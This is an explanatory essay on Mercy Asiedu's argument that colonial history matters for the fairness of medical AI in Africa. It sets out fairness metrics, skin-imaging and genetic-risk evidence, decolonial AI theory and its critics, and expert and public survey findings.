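# Mercy Asiedu on colonialism, data extraction and AI in African healthcare

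## The argument that colonial history can make medical AI unfair

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether software that makes or informs decisions serves some groups of people worse than others. The field developed largely around American anti-discrimination law and categories such as race and gender. Mercy Nyamewaa Asiedu, a Ghanaian biomedical engineer at Google Research, has argued with coauthors that the fairness of medical AI in Africa should be assessed using a different set of categories, including colonial history. They focus on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, such as past scans paired with doctors' diagnoses, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

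Asiedu grew up in Ghana and wanted to be an obstetrician. She told Duke Global Health Institute's *DGHI20 Reflections* (2026) that one of her favourite aunts had died in childbirth. She studied biomedical engineering at the University of Rochester as a fallback, liked it, and in 2014 joined a Duke University laboratory that was building cheap devices for cervical cancer screening. For her doctorate she designed the Callascope, a small camera that shows the cervix without a speculum, and wrote machine-learning software to help community health workers read the images. Reviewers had objected that women in developing countries would never use such a device. Asiedu recalled that at a hospital in Ghana, one woman tried it and told the others how easy it was, and then everybody wanted a turn. She went to MIT on a Schmidt Science fellowship and then to Google. Google Research's profile page, *Mercy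 Nyamewaa Asiedu*, lists her publications, which range from fetal heart monitoring to AfriMed-QA, a set of African medical questions for testing language models.

Asiedu and her coauthors made the fairness argument in two papers, which she led jointly with Awa Dieng, a colleague at Google. *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (2023) presented the first version at a workshop. *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* expanded it for the 2024 meeting of EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms, and added expert interviews and a survey of the public.

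### One way to measure unfairness

Suppose a tool reads medical images for signs of cancer. In each of two countries, 100 of the people it screens have cancer. It finds 90 of them in the first country and 70 in the second, so its true positive rate, the share of sick people it correctly flags, is 90% in the first and 70% in the second. A cancer patient in the second country is three times as likely to get a false all-clear.

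Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the intuition into a criterion. They call a predictor fair in the sense of "equal opportunity" when

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here Y = 1 means that the person has the condition, Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags it, and A is the person's group. The formula applies to any division of people, but its original setting was American. Hardt and colleagues opened with White House reports on discrimination by algorithm and used FICO credit scores as their worked example.

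A gap in true positive rates is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't by itself prove that the tool reads one group's images worse. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that in both countries, half of people with a large lesion and one in twenty of those with a small lesion have cancer. The tool flags every large lesion and clears every small one. The first country has 180 people with large lesions and 200 with small ones, so the tool finds 90 cancers and misses 10. The second has 140 and 600, so it finds 70 and misses 30. The true positive rates are 90% and 70%, as before, even though the tool treats identical lesions identically in both countries.

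In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove that even the best possible predictor will usually score differently across groups whose patients differ. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2024 EAAMO paper also co-wrote this one. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that equal scores can hide a real disparity. This matters for Africa because, as Asiedu and colleagues note, doctors may diagnose disease at a later stage where screening is scarce. Late tumours tend to be easier to see, so a tool could have a higher true positive rate in a country where patients are worse off. Pfohl and colleagues suggest stating one's causal assumptions and then comparing similar cases, for instance by reweighting the groups so that their mix of cases matches.

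### Why American categories fit badly

The criticism in the two papers is mostly about which attributes are included in A. According to Asiedu and colleagues, the early fairness metrics followed two ideas in US law, disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) and disparate impact (a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others). Race and gender were the relevant attributes in that setting, and researchers carried them over into medicine.

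Race is the clearest example of the difficulty. The authors put the share of Africans who are racially Black at about 80%, but most Africans identify by nationality and ethnicity, and health questionnaires on the continent don't usually ask about race. The American meaning of race comes from slavery and its aftermath in the United States, and the authors argue that it doesn't transfer directly. They keep race on their list but define its relevance differently. It matters for anti-Black discrimination worldwide and within particular countries, as between Black and white South Africans. They conclude in the 2023 paper that a model that performs equally well across races in the United States may not do so elsewhere, because the causes of the disparities differ.

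Africa has over 3,000 ethnic groups and over 2,000 languages. A tool skewed towards a country's dominant ethnic group could still pass a racial audit if everyone in the data is Black. Language differs between individuals, who speak different ethnic languages, and between countries, which have different official ones. English carries economic and educational advantages that other official languages may not.

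Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues set a precedent in India with *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), drawing on 36 interviews to argue that conventional fairness research is Western in its subgroups, values and methods. They also warned that adjusting the model alone "can be window dressing" where the distance between models and oppressed communities is large, a warning that applies to Asiedu's project. Asiedu and colleagues share some of that worry. They write that most fairness research covers only how to distribute benefits and burdens, and that in some places fairness may also require attention to history. They largely leave it to policy specialists to work out what that would demand of a hospital or a developer.

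To find the right categories they carried out what they call a scoping review, a broad survey of literature that maps a topic. They describe no search terms or rules for including studies, so it is best read as an informed proposal. It yields sixteen axes of disparity. Four belong to countries: colonial history, national income level, country of origin or residence, and official language. The other twelve belong to individuals:

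- race, ethnicity, ethnic language and skin tone
- religion, gender, sexual orientation and age
- rural or urban location, literacy and education, socio-economic status, and disability

The authors also mark which of these have historically been collected or used. They classify colonial history as accessible but unrecorded.

### From colonial rule to a wrong diagnosis

Points from the two papers can be combined to explain how colonial rule, which formally ended decades ago, could make a scan-reading tool err today, though neither paper sets them out as a single chain. Colonial rule left countries with low incomes and weak infrastructure. Hospitals therefore keep paper records and own few scanners, so there is little local data for training AI models. Developers then import models trained elsewhere, which make mistakes on patients unlike those in their training data.

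The first link in the argument is the only one that involves colonialism, and it has the weakest support. In 2023 Asiedu and colleagues asserted, without citing a source, that colonialism and its structural consequences "link to national income level". In 2024 they dropped that sentence from their discussion of income and instead reported their interviewees' view that colonialism left countries economically and technologically behind. Alongside the claim, they cite scholarship on unequal partnerships in global health and on colonialism as a cause of ill health in Tanzania and Puerto Rico. This makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show how much of today's shortage of scanners is due to colonial rule and how much to what governments, lenders and donors did afterwards.

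The middle links have better support. Under the World Bank classification the authors use, Africa has 24 low-income countries, 17 lower-middle-income, 6 upper-middle-income and one high-income, the Seychelles. They cite work on African research governance to argue that, as a result, governments fund little research and the choice of problem follows outside funders more than local need. They also cite sources for the claims that most patient records in most African countries are still on paper, that imaging machines are scarce and mainly urban, and that sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest rate of accredited clinical laboratories. According to the 2023 paper, patients typically go to an outside laboratory for tests and carry the results back to the clinician themselves, so the results may never join the rest of the record. Household health surveys are the big exception to the scarcity of data.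 They are large and go back years, but self-reported answers can be unreliable.

Asiedu and her coauthors argue mostly from common sense that importing models links colonial history to unfair medical AI. Training a large model is expensive, so where local data are scarce it is tempting to adjust an existing one, a step known as fine-tuning. They call this common but don't count how often it happens. They add that such tools may arrive with little regulation, a danger that Abeba Birhane and, separately, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac had already described as algorithmic colonialism.

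The technical term for the last step in the argument is distribution shift, which means that the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Asiedu and colleagues separate three kinds. In a demographic shift, the make-up of the groups changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on light skin is used to detect the same disease on dark skin. In a label shift, the outcomes change, because the diseases common in an African clinic are rare in the Western training set. They cite earlier research on how models fail under such shifts, but neither paper tests a model, which they named as future work in 2023. Other people's experiments will have to establish whether this last step holds, and for which of the three reasons.

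### Skin images

Asiedu and colleagues use skin disease as an example, and a Ugandan telehealth company has tested almost exactly the case they describe. *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of running 123 patient photographs, all of very dark skin, through First Derm's app Skin Image Search. First Derm had trained the app on 63,237 images, of which an estimated 5 to 10% showed black skin. The app returns five candidate diagnoses. By First Derm's figures, the five included the right one 69.9% of the time, but they did so for 21 of the 123 Ugandan images (17%).

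That is a terrible result, which the researchers attribute mainly to a shortage of dark skin in the training set. Their breakdown by disease suggests another cause. The app got 80% of dermatitis images right but none of the 33 images of fungal infections, the largest group. Every patient had the same skin type, so skin tone can't explain why the app did well on one disease and failed completely on another. The researchers note that dermatitis is common in Western settings and fungal disease less so. The numbers should be read with some caution, because three general practitioners made the reference diagnoses without laboratory tests. The dermatitis figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest, since 80% of the 20 images in that group would be 16, more than the 11 images for which the app's first guess was correct.

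Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effects of disease type and skin tone in a more controlled comparison, and their results suggest the same conclusion. They took a model trained on images of skin cancers and other growths, kept it fixed, and fitted a simple classifier on top of it. Its balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the disease categories, was 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would score about 0.14. On a second collection, in which diagnosis was broadly constant and skin tone varied, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring skin tones was 0.14, and the lightest skin scored lowest. Across the four models they tried, this gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.18, with neither lighter nor darker skin consistently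 scoring worse.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, had earlier tested a dermatology model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. Kunwor and colleagues interpret that work as showing that errors were more closely related to the type of condition than to the patient's demographics. Neither group used African patients. Kunwor and colleagues used American image sets as stand-ins and had only 55 to 77 test images per skin-tone group, so they could easily have missed a real effect of skin tone.

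None of this refutes the argument. If anything, it strengthens the last step, since a model can fail African patients badly even where skin tone explains little of the failure. But it does suggest that the authors illustrated the argument with the weaker mechanism. The 2023 paper included label shift in a three-part list. In 2024 Asiedu and colleagues dropped the list and kept the light-skin example, and a developer guided by that example alone might collect more images of dark skin, but of the wrong diseases.

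### Genetic data

The second case is omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. African data make up only 1% of omics databases, according to a 2021 article by Hamdi and colleagues that both of Asiedu's papers cite. Later counts use different measures but look little better. In *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026) report that, as of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in genome-wide studies, which search the whole genome for variants associated with a disease. *Africa's emerging role in precision oncology* puts the share for people of African ancestry at under 3%. That category commonly includes African Americans, so the share who live in Africa is even smaller.

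These studies usually produce a genetic risk score. To calculate it, researchers multiply the number of copies of each variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2) by a weight estimated in the original study, then add up the results. The weights work less well in other populations because the listed variant is often only near the one that causes harm, and populations differ in which variants occur together, how common they are, and the environments people live in. One set of scores for 17 traits, built on European participants in the UK Biobank, predicted 4.5 times less well in Africans than in Europeans, according to *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data*. The argument runs from scarce African data to imported tools to worse predictions, and this is the last step for which there are figures.

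Genetic data from one population of African ancestry may not give good predictions for another. Kamiza, Toure and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations*, tested scores for LDL cholesterol on 2,598 Zulu people in South Africa. A score built from European data explained 1.61% of the variation between individuals, while one built from African American data explained 8.14%, as advocates of African data would hope. But in a Ugandan cohort the African American score explained only 0.026%. The researchers suspect that genetic and environmental differences together explain this, since the South Africans lived in and around the city of Durban and the Ugandans in rural villages.

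Similarly, *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* reports that high-risk variants of the gene APOL1, which are strongly associated with kidney disease in African Americans, are much rarer in continental Africa and have weaker effects there. "African data" is therefore too broad a category to be the remedy, and "formerly colonised" is broader still. Britain once ruled both Uganda and the Zulu kingdom's territory, yet performance differs more than three-hundredfold between the two cohorts.

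### Can anyone audit a model for colonial history?

Colonial history is hard to audit as A in the formula, because an audit needs at least two groups with a fair number of people in each. In a Kenyan hospital's data, everyone has the same value of A, so there is no second group to compare. Nearly everyone across sub-Saharan Africa has that value too, since Asiedu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the region shares a colonial history.

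Colonial history does vary between continents, but it coincides with almost every other difference between Africa and Europe, including income, climate, disease and the number of scanners. The papers also don't define it, which leaves unclear how to classify the United States, itself a former colony. Hardt and colleagues proved that tests using only predictions, outcomes and group labels cannot distinguish between causal explanations that produce the same figures. An auditor could therefore find a large gap between former colonies and former colonisers without knowing whether colonialism, poverty or tinea caused it.

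The 2023 paper counts Ethiopia and Liberia as the only African countries that Europeans did not colonise, so comparing them with former colonies might help separate the effects of colonial history from those of income and infrastructure. If imported tools fail there just as they fail in Kenya or Ghana, the cause is probably income and infrastructure, whatever first shaped those conditions. Two countries make a small sample, and Italy did occupy Ethiopia in the 1930s, but neither paper tries the comparison even informally.

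Asiedu and colleagues offer a partial answer by distinguishing axes of disparity from fairness attributes. An axis of disparity affects every stage, from the choice of problem to the way a clinic uses the finished tool, while a fairness attribute is an axis that bears specifically on the data and the model. By those definitions, colonial history seems to work well as an axis but poorly as an attribute. It prompts sensible questions that error rates can't answer, such as who decided that a disease was worth a tool, who paid, and whose hospitals supplied the images. Yet Asiedu and colleagues explicitly propose it as an attribute, and one that could cause six of the seven kinds of bias they define. They leave out aggregation bias, which comes from lumping unlike groups together, even though giving most of a continent a single label creates that very risk.

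They leave for future work the question of how to build the proposed attributes into existing methods for reducing bias. Ethnicity, language and rural location seem much better suited to this than colonial history, because they vary within a country and could be recorded. Finer colonial categories, such as which power ruled and for how long, would vary more, though official language already captures a good part of that variation.

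### What the authors recommend

Asiedu and colleagues put structural change first, namely access to basic care and more public and private money for health and research. They then make four recommendations for people who build machine-learning tools.

1. **Set fairness criteria locally.** Researchers, policymakers and others should decide together which groups and which definitions matter, in line with local laws and beliefs. The authors want several disciplines involved partly because a purely mathematical rule can make things worse for everybody. In the invented example above, a developer could satisfy equal opportunity by degrading the tool in the first country until it, too, missed 30 cancers in 100.
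2. **Choose problems jointly.** Outside organisations with their own incentives can settle which diseases get attention, and that in turn settles which data anyone collects. Affected communities should have a say at this stage. No later correction to a model will make up for having built the wrong one.
3. **Expect mistrust of foreign technology.** The authors infer from their interviews that many people distrust tools from former colonial powers, and they want deployment plans to allow for it. This is the one recommendation of the four in which colonial history does work that poverty could not do, since a poor country with no such past would have less reason to be suspicious.
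4. **Be careful with pretrained models.** A model that is fair on its original data may not stay fair after fine-tuning or in a new country, even when its makers corrected for bias in training. Kunwor and colleagues offer some hope of a cheap check and repair. Starting from a model trained broadly on dermatology, about ten labelled images per disease category were enough to recover most of the performance they could get. They call it a potential recipe that still needs validating, and the images would have to come from the clinics that mean to use the tool.

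## Decolonial theories of AI and their critics

Asiedu and colleagues drew on decolonial AI, earlier scholarship that uses theories about the after-effects of colonialism to criticise how companies and governments build AI and to suggest alternatives. If this scholarship can show that colonialism explains something about bad tools that poverty doesn't, it would fix the weakest part of their argument. Some critics doubt that it can, and others think its proposals don't go far enough.

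### Coloniality in algorithms

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Mohamed, Png and Isaac address AI researchers. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, which, like Google, belongs to Alphabet. Their key term, coloniality, means the patterns of power between coloniser and colonised that outlast formal colonial rule. Following the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, they look for these patterns in political authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. For example, a country may have governed itself for sixty years and still train its doctors in the coloniser's language and with the coloniser's textbooks. They therefore distinguish territorial decolonisation, which happens when the coloniser leaves, from structural decolonisation, which means undoing the arrangements left behind and is the subject of their paper.

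They sort the harms of AI into three kinds. One is algorithmic oppression, in which automated systems help keep one group subordinate to another. Their examples include Kenya's biometric identity scheme. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, explains that enrolment required documents such as a national identity card and a birth certificate, which minorities with a history of facing discrimination had struggled to get.

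In algorithmic exploitation, a company or institution takes unfair advantage of people who are already disadvantaged. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, and meant to use them later in the United States and Britain. The dates only partly support this account, since the Kenyan election came after the firm had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. But ethicists call the practice of testing tools where protections are weaker "ethics dumping", and it could easily occur with medical software too.

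Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules and policies concentrate power or assets in a few hands. One cited example is the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not think it reflected their interests.

Mohamed and colleagues propose three tactics, which they admit don't add up to a method. The first, "critical technical practice", is a phrase from the computer scientist Philip Agre. It asks engineers to question their assumptions while they build, instead of leaving this to a later review. A fairness researcher, for example, would ask whom the standard definition of fairness protects. The second, "reverse tutelage", has people at the centre learn from people at the margins. In one case they cite, users exposed the limits of a model that scored text for toxicity, and its makers documented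 improvements in later releases. The third is to build political communities that can contest a system or get it reversed, and that deal with developers as allies, not as recipients of charity. Mohamed and colleagues name the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation, as one such community.

They argue the causal question mostly by historical parallel. They also cite a 2012 study by Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego as showing that economic inequality today has colonial roots, but that study covers the Americas, so it supports Asiedu's claim about African incomes only by analogy.

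### Companies in the place of governments

Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, argues that technology corporations now use their hold on digital infrastructure to seek the kind of control that colonial states once had. She thinks this harms Africa because the imported tools suit it badly and crowd out local ones.

Her medical example is mammography without AI, which a 2019 study by Black and Richmond judged a poor way to reduce deaths from breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there tend to be younger, to arrive with advanced disease and to have few treatment options, so physical examination would serve them better. An AI tool that read every mammogram perfectly would have the same problem. The example illustrates why Asiedu and colleagues want to judge the choice of problem as well as the model.

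As evidence of dependence, Birhane reports that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, while local firms mostly write add-ons. The figure comes from a web page by the group Knowledge Commons Brasil and is best treated as rough. Birhane says she rejects "a particular business model", not AI in general or everything made in the West. She cites a Kenyan researcher's model for detecting disease in cassava plants as an example of what she would like to see more of.

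The most sweeping theory is data colonialism. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, argue that companies now use data to take value from human life on a scale comparable with the land seizures that began historical colonialism. Those seizures supplied the resources for industrial capitalism, and Couldry and Mejias expect data extraction to lay the foundations of something equally large. They use the term "data colonialism" literally, whereas earlier writers had used it as a metaphor.

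Their theory covers North Americans, Europeans and Chinese people as well as Africans. That breadth makes it less useful for Asiedu's purposes, because if companies are colonising everybody's data, the theory can't by itself explain why a scan-reading tool would serve Ghanaians worse than Germans.

### What Asiedu's papers take and add

Mohamed and colleagues had already suggested that a decolonial approach would let analysts move beyond North American and European categories of identity. Asiedu and colleagues turned that suggestion into a list of sixteen axes of disparity, which a developer can at least check a dataset against. They also shifted the focus to African health. The main medical case in *Decolonial AI* is an American tool that used past spending to estimate medical need, and so turned away African American patients more often. Asiedu and colleagues say that earlier work on colonialism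 and AI had not gathered Africans' opinions, which their 2024 paper set out to do.

The opinions may be the most valuable addition, because the field has so little evidence of any kind. In *Between the hype and harm*, Tapera and Mgutshini (2026) screened 1,588 records on AI and health equity in sub-Saharan Africa and kept 23 sources, only four of them empirical. They grouped the 23 sources by theme, and cited Asiedu's 2024 and 2025 papers under themes such as algorithmic bias, infrastructure and trust, but not under governance and data colonialism. These reviewers, at least, used the papers as evidence about how well AI would work for Africans and who would trust it, and relied on other sources for evidence about colonial power.

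Part of Birhane's critique is also missing from Asiedu's work. Birhane names Google, Asiedu's employer, among the companies whose control of African digital infrastructure she objects to. None of the 2024 paper's four recommendations to developers deals with business models or with who owns the finished tool.

### Whether colonialism explains the case

Most of the critics wrote before Asiedu's first paper came out in 2023, so they criticise the wider scholarship. The most demanding is the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò of Cornell University, whose *Against Decolonisation* (2022) is about philosophy, history and language, not AI. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, quotes him calling the prevailing view of colonialism "necessarily and justifiably negative". Táíwò accepts decolonisation in its original sense, in which a colony becomes self-governing, but objects to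 a later sense, in which former colonies must also give up every idea, institution and practice that has a trace of the colonial past.

Part of his objection is about causes. He writes that anyone who invokes colonialism should specify exactly how it features in the explanation and why that explanation is better than the alternatives. He thinks scholars rarely do this.

Some of Asiedu's axes do better on Táíwò's test than others. Official language passes, as an example from Táíwò's own schooldays shows. Pupils from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, once spent a week at his school in Ìbàdàn, Nigeria. The visitors practised their English and the hosts their French, and they discovered only on the last evening that most of them were Yorùbá and could have talked in their own language. It is hard to explain without colonial rule why one group had learned French and the other English. If a medical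 chatbot works well in English and badly in French, colonial history is clearly part of the reason. The shortage of scanners doesn't pass yet, because neither of Asiedu's papers weighs colonial rule against other causes.

Táíwò also objects that if scholars treat whatever came with the coloniser as an imposition, they leave no room for Africans who took up foreign things and made them their own. One of his examples is the jùjú music of King Sunny Ade, a Yorùbá genre with electric guitars and accordions at its core. In 2017, Antonio Casilli made a similar complaint about research on digital labour. According to Couldry and Mejias, he argued that loose talk of colonialism casts whole countries as powerless victims, but he still wanted a more careful decolonial approach.

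The complaint applies directly to some of the AI literature. Birhane describes a 2019 technology conference in Tangier, full of ministers and policymakers from Africa and Asia, where the audience applauded each new machine-learning tool. She attributes the applause to evangelism and blind trust. Táíwò would presumably want to know what reasons these people had. The Osaka summit is also an odd example of dispossession, since three governments were asked to sign something and refused. The best answer on Birhane's behalf is that a health ministry with few local products and little capacity to test foreign ones chooses under pressure, even if it chooses freely.

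In the review essay *Against Decolonization*, Nyamnjoh (2024) offers a more general reply. The decolonisation that Táíwò attacks does exist, Nyamnjoh writes, but Táíwò mentions its main exponents, the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni and a Latin American school of theorists, only in footnotes. The writers Táíwò discusses in the main text, such as Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, hold milder views. This reply doesn't clear decolonial AI of Táíwò's criticism, because Mohamed and colleagues take their idea of coloniality from Ndlovu-Gatsheni and the Latin Americans. Their own caution is a better defence, since they warn against dividing the world into "West and the rest" and insist that colonialism was never only imposition. They also welcome "creole technologies", foreign tools that people adapt to local ends, which sounds much like what Táíwò admires in jùjú.

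### Whether a fairness audit decolonises anything

Tuck and Yang (2012) criticise from the opposite direction in *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, which is about education research, chiefly in the United States, and does not discuss fairness metrics. For them, decolonisation means returning land to Indigenous people. They argue that scholars who speak of decolonising schools or methods turn it into a metaphor, which lets the beneficiaries of colonialism feel absolved while they keep what they have. They call such gestures "moves to innocence". A technology company could make one by adding colonial history to a checklist and changing nothing else.

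Asiedu and colleagues can answer that in their papers' titles they claim only to "globalize" fairness. A second answer is that Tuck and Yang are mainly concerned with settler colonies, where the coloniser came to stay. They expect decolonisation to look different where the coloniser mostly extracted wealth, as in much of Africa, and suggest that there it could mean seizing that wealth. But they include genetic material among the things that outsiders still extract. In medical AI the wealth would be datasets and models, so their objection would still apply, but to the ownership of these instead of land.

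Kakraba, Agyemang and Srivastav (2026), in *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health*, make that point about health AI. If a Kenyan health system relies on a model that an American company owns and trained on Kenyan data, they argue, the system stays colonial even if its predictions are unbiased. They want communities to control how a model reasons and who owns it, in addition to having data sovereignty, which is a country's or community's authority over how others store, share and use its data.

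This seems too dismissive of accuracy. In the invented example of the cancer tool, closing the gap between the two countries would find 20 more cancers in every 100, no matter who held the patent. Ownership still matters because an outside owner could raise the price or withdraw the tool, and the next 20 patients would be wrongly told they didn't have cancer.

Rachel Adams, a researcher based in South Africa, shares the decolonial view of AI. Her book *The New Empire of AI* traces continuities between the building of empires and the spread of AI, according to EthicsLab's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025). In 2021 she asked whether it was possible to decolonise AI at all. She criticised AI ethics as itself a colonial way of reasoning, and AI for dividing people by race.

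Her criticism poses a problem for Asiedu's list, because a dataset that records everybody's ethnicity can also be used to sort people by ethnicity, as colonial administrators often did. The practical reply is that the equal opportunity formula needs a value for A, and a hospital that refuses to record patients' ethnic languages won't learn that its tool fails speakers of one of them. Which risk is worse probably depends on the country and on who can see the records.

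### Whether data is like land

The land comparison in data colonialism has drawn separate criticism. Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, objects that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as if it had a fixed essence, cut off from its material history, and argues that China in particular fits their account badly. A Lawfare review of their later book *Data Grab* calls the comparison misleading because it suggests that data, like ore, has a raw form. That is a fair point in medicine. A scan is of little use for training a diagnostic model until a doctor has attached a diagnosis to it, so whoever takes labelled scans is taking skilled work. But as the review notes, Couldry and Mejias say in the book that they mean a new colonialism, not a literal comparison with the old.

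A simpler difficulty with the colonial analogy is that a hospital still has its scans after letting a company copy them, whereas a farmer whose land a coloniser seizes can no longer farm it. The hospital can still use the scans or offer them to others. Defenders of the analogy must therefore point to other losses, and they can do so fairly convincingly. The company may keep a model trained on the scans closed and sell it back to the hospital. Patients can't recover their privacy once a copy has left the hospital. If the contract gives the company exclusive use, the hospital loses the right to share the scans even though it still has the files.

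Data colonialism is hard to combine with Asiedu's argument. Critics of data extraction object that outsiders take too much from Africans for too little in return, whereas the failures in skin imaging and genetic prediction happen because training sets contain too little African data. Both can be true, but the quickest way to fix those failures is to send more African data to the companies and laboratories that build the models, which is what critics of extraction fear. Whether the two concerns can be reconciled depends only on the terms of the exchange.

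### Turning the theory into procedures

Since 2025 several authors have tried to turn the theory into procedures institutions could follow. In *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl (2025) build on the impact assessments that regulators and companies already use to look for harm in AI systems. They reviewed 39 such documents and found that they cover privacy, human rights and bias extensively and regularly mention consulting stakeholders, but rarely address who defined the problem, whose knowledge counts or who benefits. Eke and colleagues want assessors to consider these questions at every stage, from the first idea to deployment. They present their approach as an addition to existing frameworks such as HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for judging an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

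They considered only documents in English and gave priority to leading regulators such as the European Commission and America's standards institute, which partly explains the finding that assessments reflect the concerns of rich countries.

In the case of First Derm's skin app, which was tested in Uganda, asking at the start who defined the problem might have led the developers to notice that they needed more images of fungal infections. But asking what local patients suffer from would have shown the same need without any theory of coloniality. Táíwò makes the general point that people already do many of the tasks assigned to decolonising without using the word. The new assessment is more useful for asking who benefits, a question that people doing a purely clinical evaluation have no reason to raise.

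Racine (2025), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Meet Global Healthcare Challenges*, proposes a Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessment for healthcare. Its six connected steps aim to redress inequity as well as prevent new harm. Racine wants affected communities to help govern the tool, and draws on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands a person through their relations with others. Racine illustrates the assessment with an AI-powered maternal health system in sub-Saharan Africa.

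Neither proposal is supported by a trial. Eke and colleagues reviewed the literature, and Racine used the maternal health case to illustrate the six steps. Testing whether such an assessment changes anything would require comparing tools developed with and without one.

Kakraba and colleagues look to engineering instead. In federated learning, a central server sends a model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own records, which never leave the building, and returns only the adjusted parameters. The server combines these into a better model and sends it out again, until the model performs well enough. Kakraba and colleagues concede that local computing is expensive and that many partners are hard to govern. The method also doesn't settle who will own the model, the question they care about most, since whoever runs the central server could still end up owning it. They therefore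 want agreements that keep the finished model available to the communities whose data trained it.

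## What experts and the public said in interviews, surveys and a randomised test

Asiedu and her coauthors asked two groups about colonialism and AI: specialists who work on health or AI in Africa, and educated adults in five African countries. The answers show whether people who might build, use or depend on AI tools think colonial history matters, and why, but they can't show whether a model misreads a scan.

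### One survey behind two papers

The 2024 EAAMO paper reported the first results. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), named after the Akan Twi word for "to understand", then reported more of the same material. Both papers use the same survey of 672 people. Their interviews also overlap, since what seems to be the same Nigerian doctor calls colonialism a purely exploitative economic venture in both. The second paper therefore adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the first.

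The survey firm GutCheck questioned the general population sample online and in English from 14 to 21 November 2023. It recruited 169 people in Nigeria, 128 in South Africa, and 125 each in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. Participants had to be adults who had finished secondary school, had at least heard of AI, and could read complex technical English at a native or near-native level. About 70% had a university degree, 57% were under 30, and only 2% were in their fifties. The authors give a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points for the whole sample, but this accounts only for chance, not for the exclusion of people who failed the screening. The authors acknowledge that those excluded include the people most likely to be marginalised.

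The team advertised the expert interviews through its own networks, AI groups and social media. About 445 people signed up, and the team chose 50 after five rounds of shortlisting, 11 of whom lived outside Africa. Each video interview lasted at least 90 minutes.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about how many experts took part. Its abstract gives 30, its table of participants lists 50, and its methods section reports that 57 filled in a questionnaire and 28 completed an interview. An earlier abstract by Asiedu and colleagues on Google's website gives 28 experts, and 625 members of the public instead of 672. The number of experts for the question about colonialism must be 28, because the published percentages are only possible with that total.

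### The experts who saw a link

Interviewers introduced the topic by saying that most African countries had been colonies and that, by some accounts, the effects still hold them back. They then asked whether the history of colonialism affects how AI is applied to health in former colonies. Sixteen experts said yes, ten said no and two said maybe.

Asiedu and colleagues write in their abstract that experts "generally expressed a shared view" that colonial history is relevant, but in their results they describe opinion as divided, which is more accurate. Even if the 28 had been a random sample of African experts, 16 yes answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The introduction to the question also probably led some people to say yes.

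Several experts gave economic reasons, saying that colonial rule had left their countries behind and so dependent on former colonial powers that AI might develop only in the sectors that interested those powers. One digital health specialist complained that most leaders of the AI sector in the specialist's country were British or French and biased it towards their own way of working. A Kenyan policy specialist worried that if developers keep bypassing health ministries, local people will see the tools as "things from the West" rather than their own.

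A young Kenyan doctor feared that former colonisers would bring in AI models to mine Africans' information, with no local control over how much the models processed. The Nigerian doctor said that British colonial medicine existed to treat the colonists, and that the British took an interest in Africans' health only when they needed to employ them. As a result, the doctor said, Nigerians question the altruism of foreign health programmes such as immunisation, and might question that of AI too.

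Much of the evidence on mistrust concerns what other people might think. One Kenyan public health researcher said that a few people might suspect the West of using AI to colonise them again, which would make adoption difficult. But the researcher also said that colonialism was "so long ago" and that Africans could now make their own decisions, and so was predicting mistrust rather than expressing it. This matters because the authors' advice to expect mistrust of foreign technology is based on these interviews.

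Some of the most useful answers described divisions within Africa. One expert said that the colonial powers in Zambia had favoured five or six of its 72 tribes, and that some regions were still better educated and more receptive to technology as a result. Another expected Nigeria and Kenya to move faster than Senegal and Ivory Coast because technology mostly works in English. A developer could at least use these answers to choose which groups to compare, though the data would record them by ethnicity, region or language, not colonial history.

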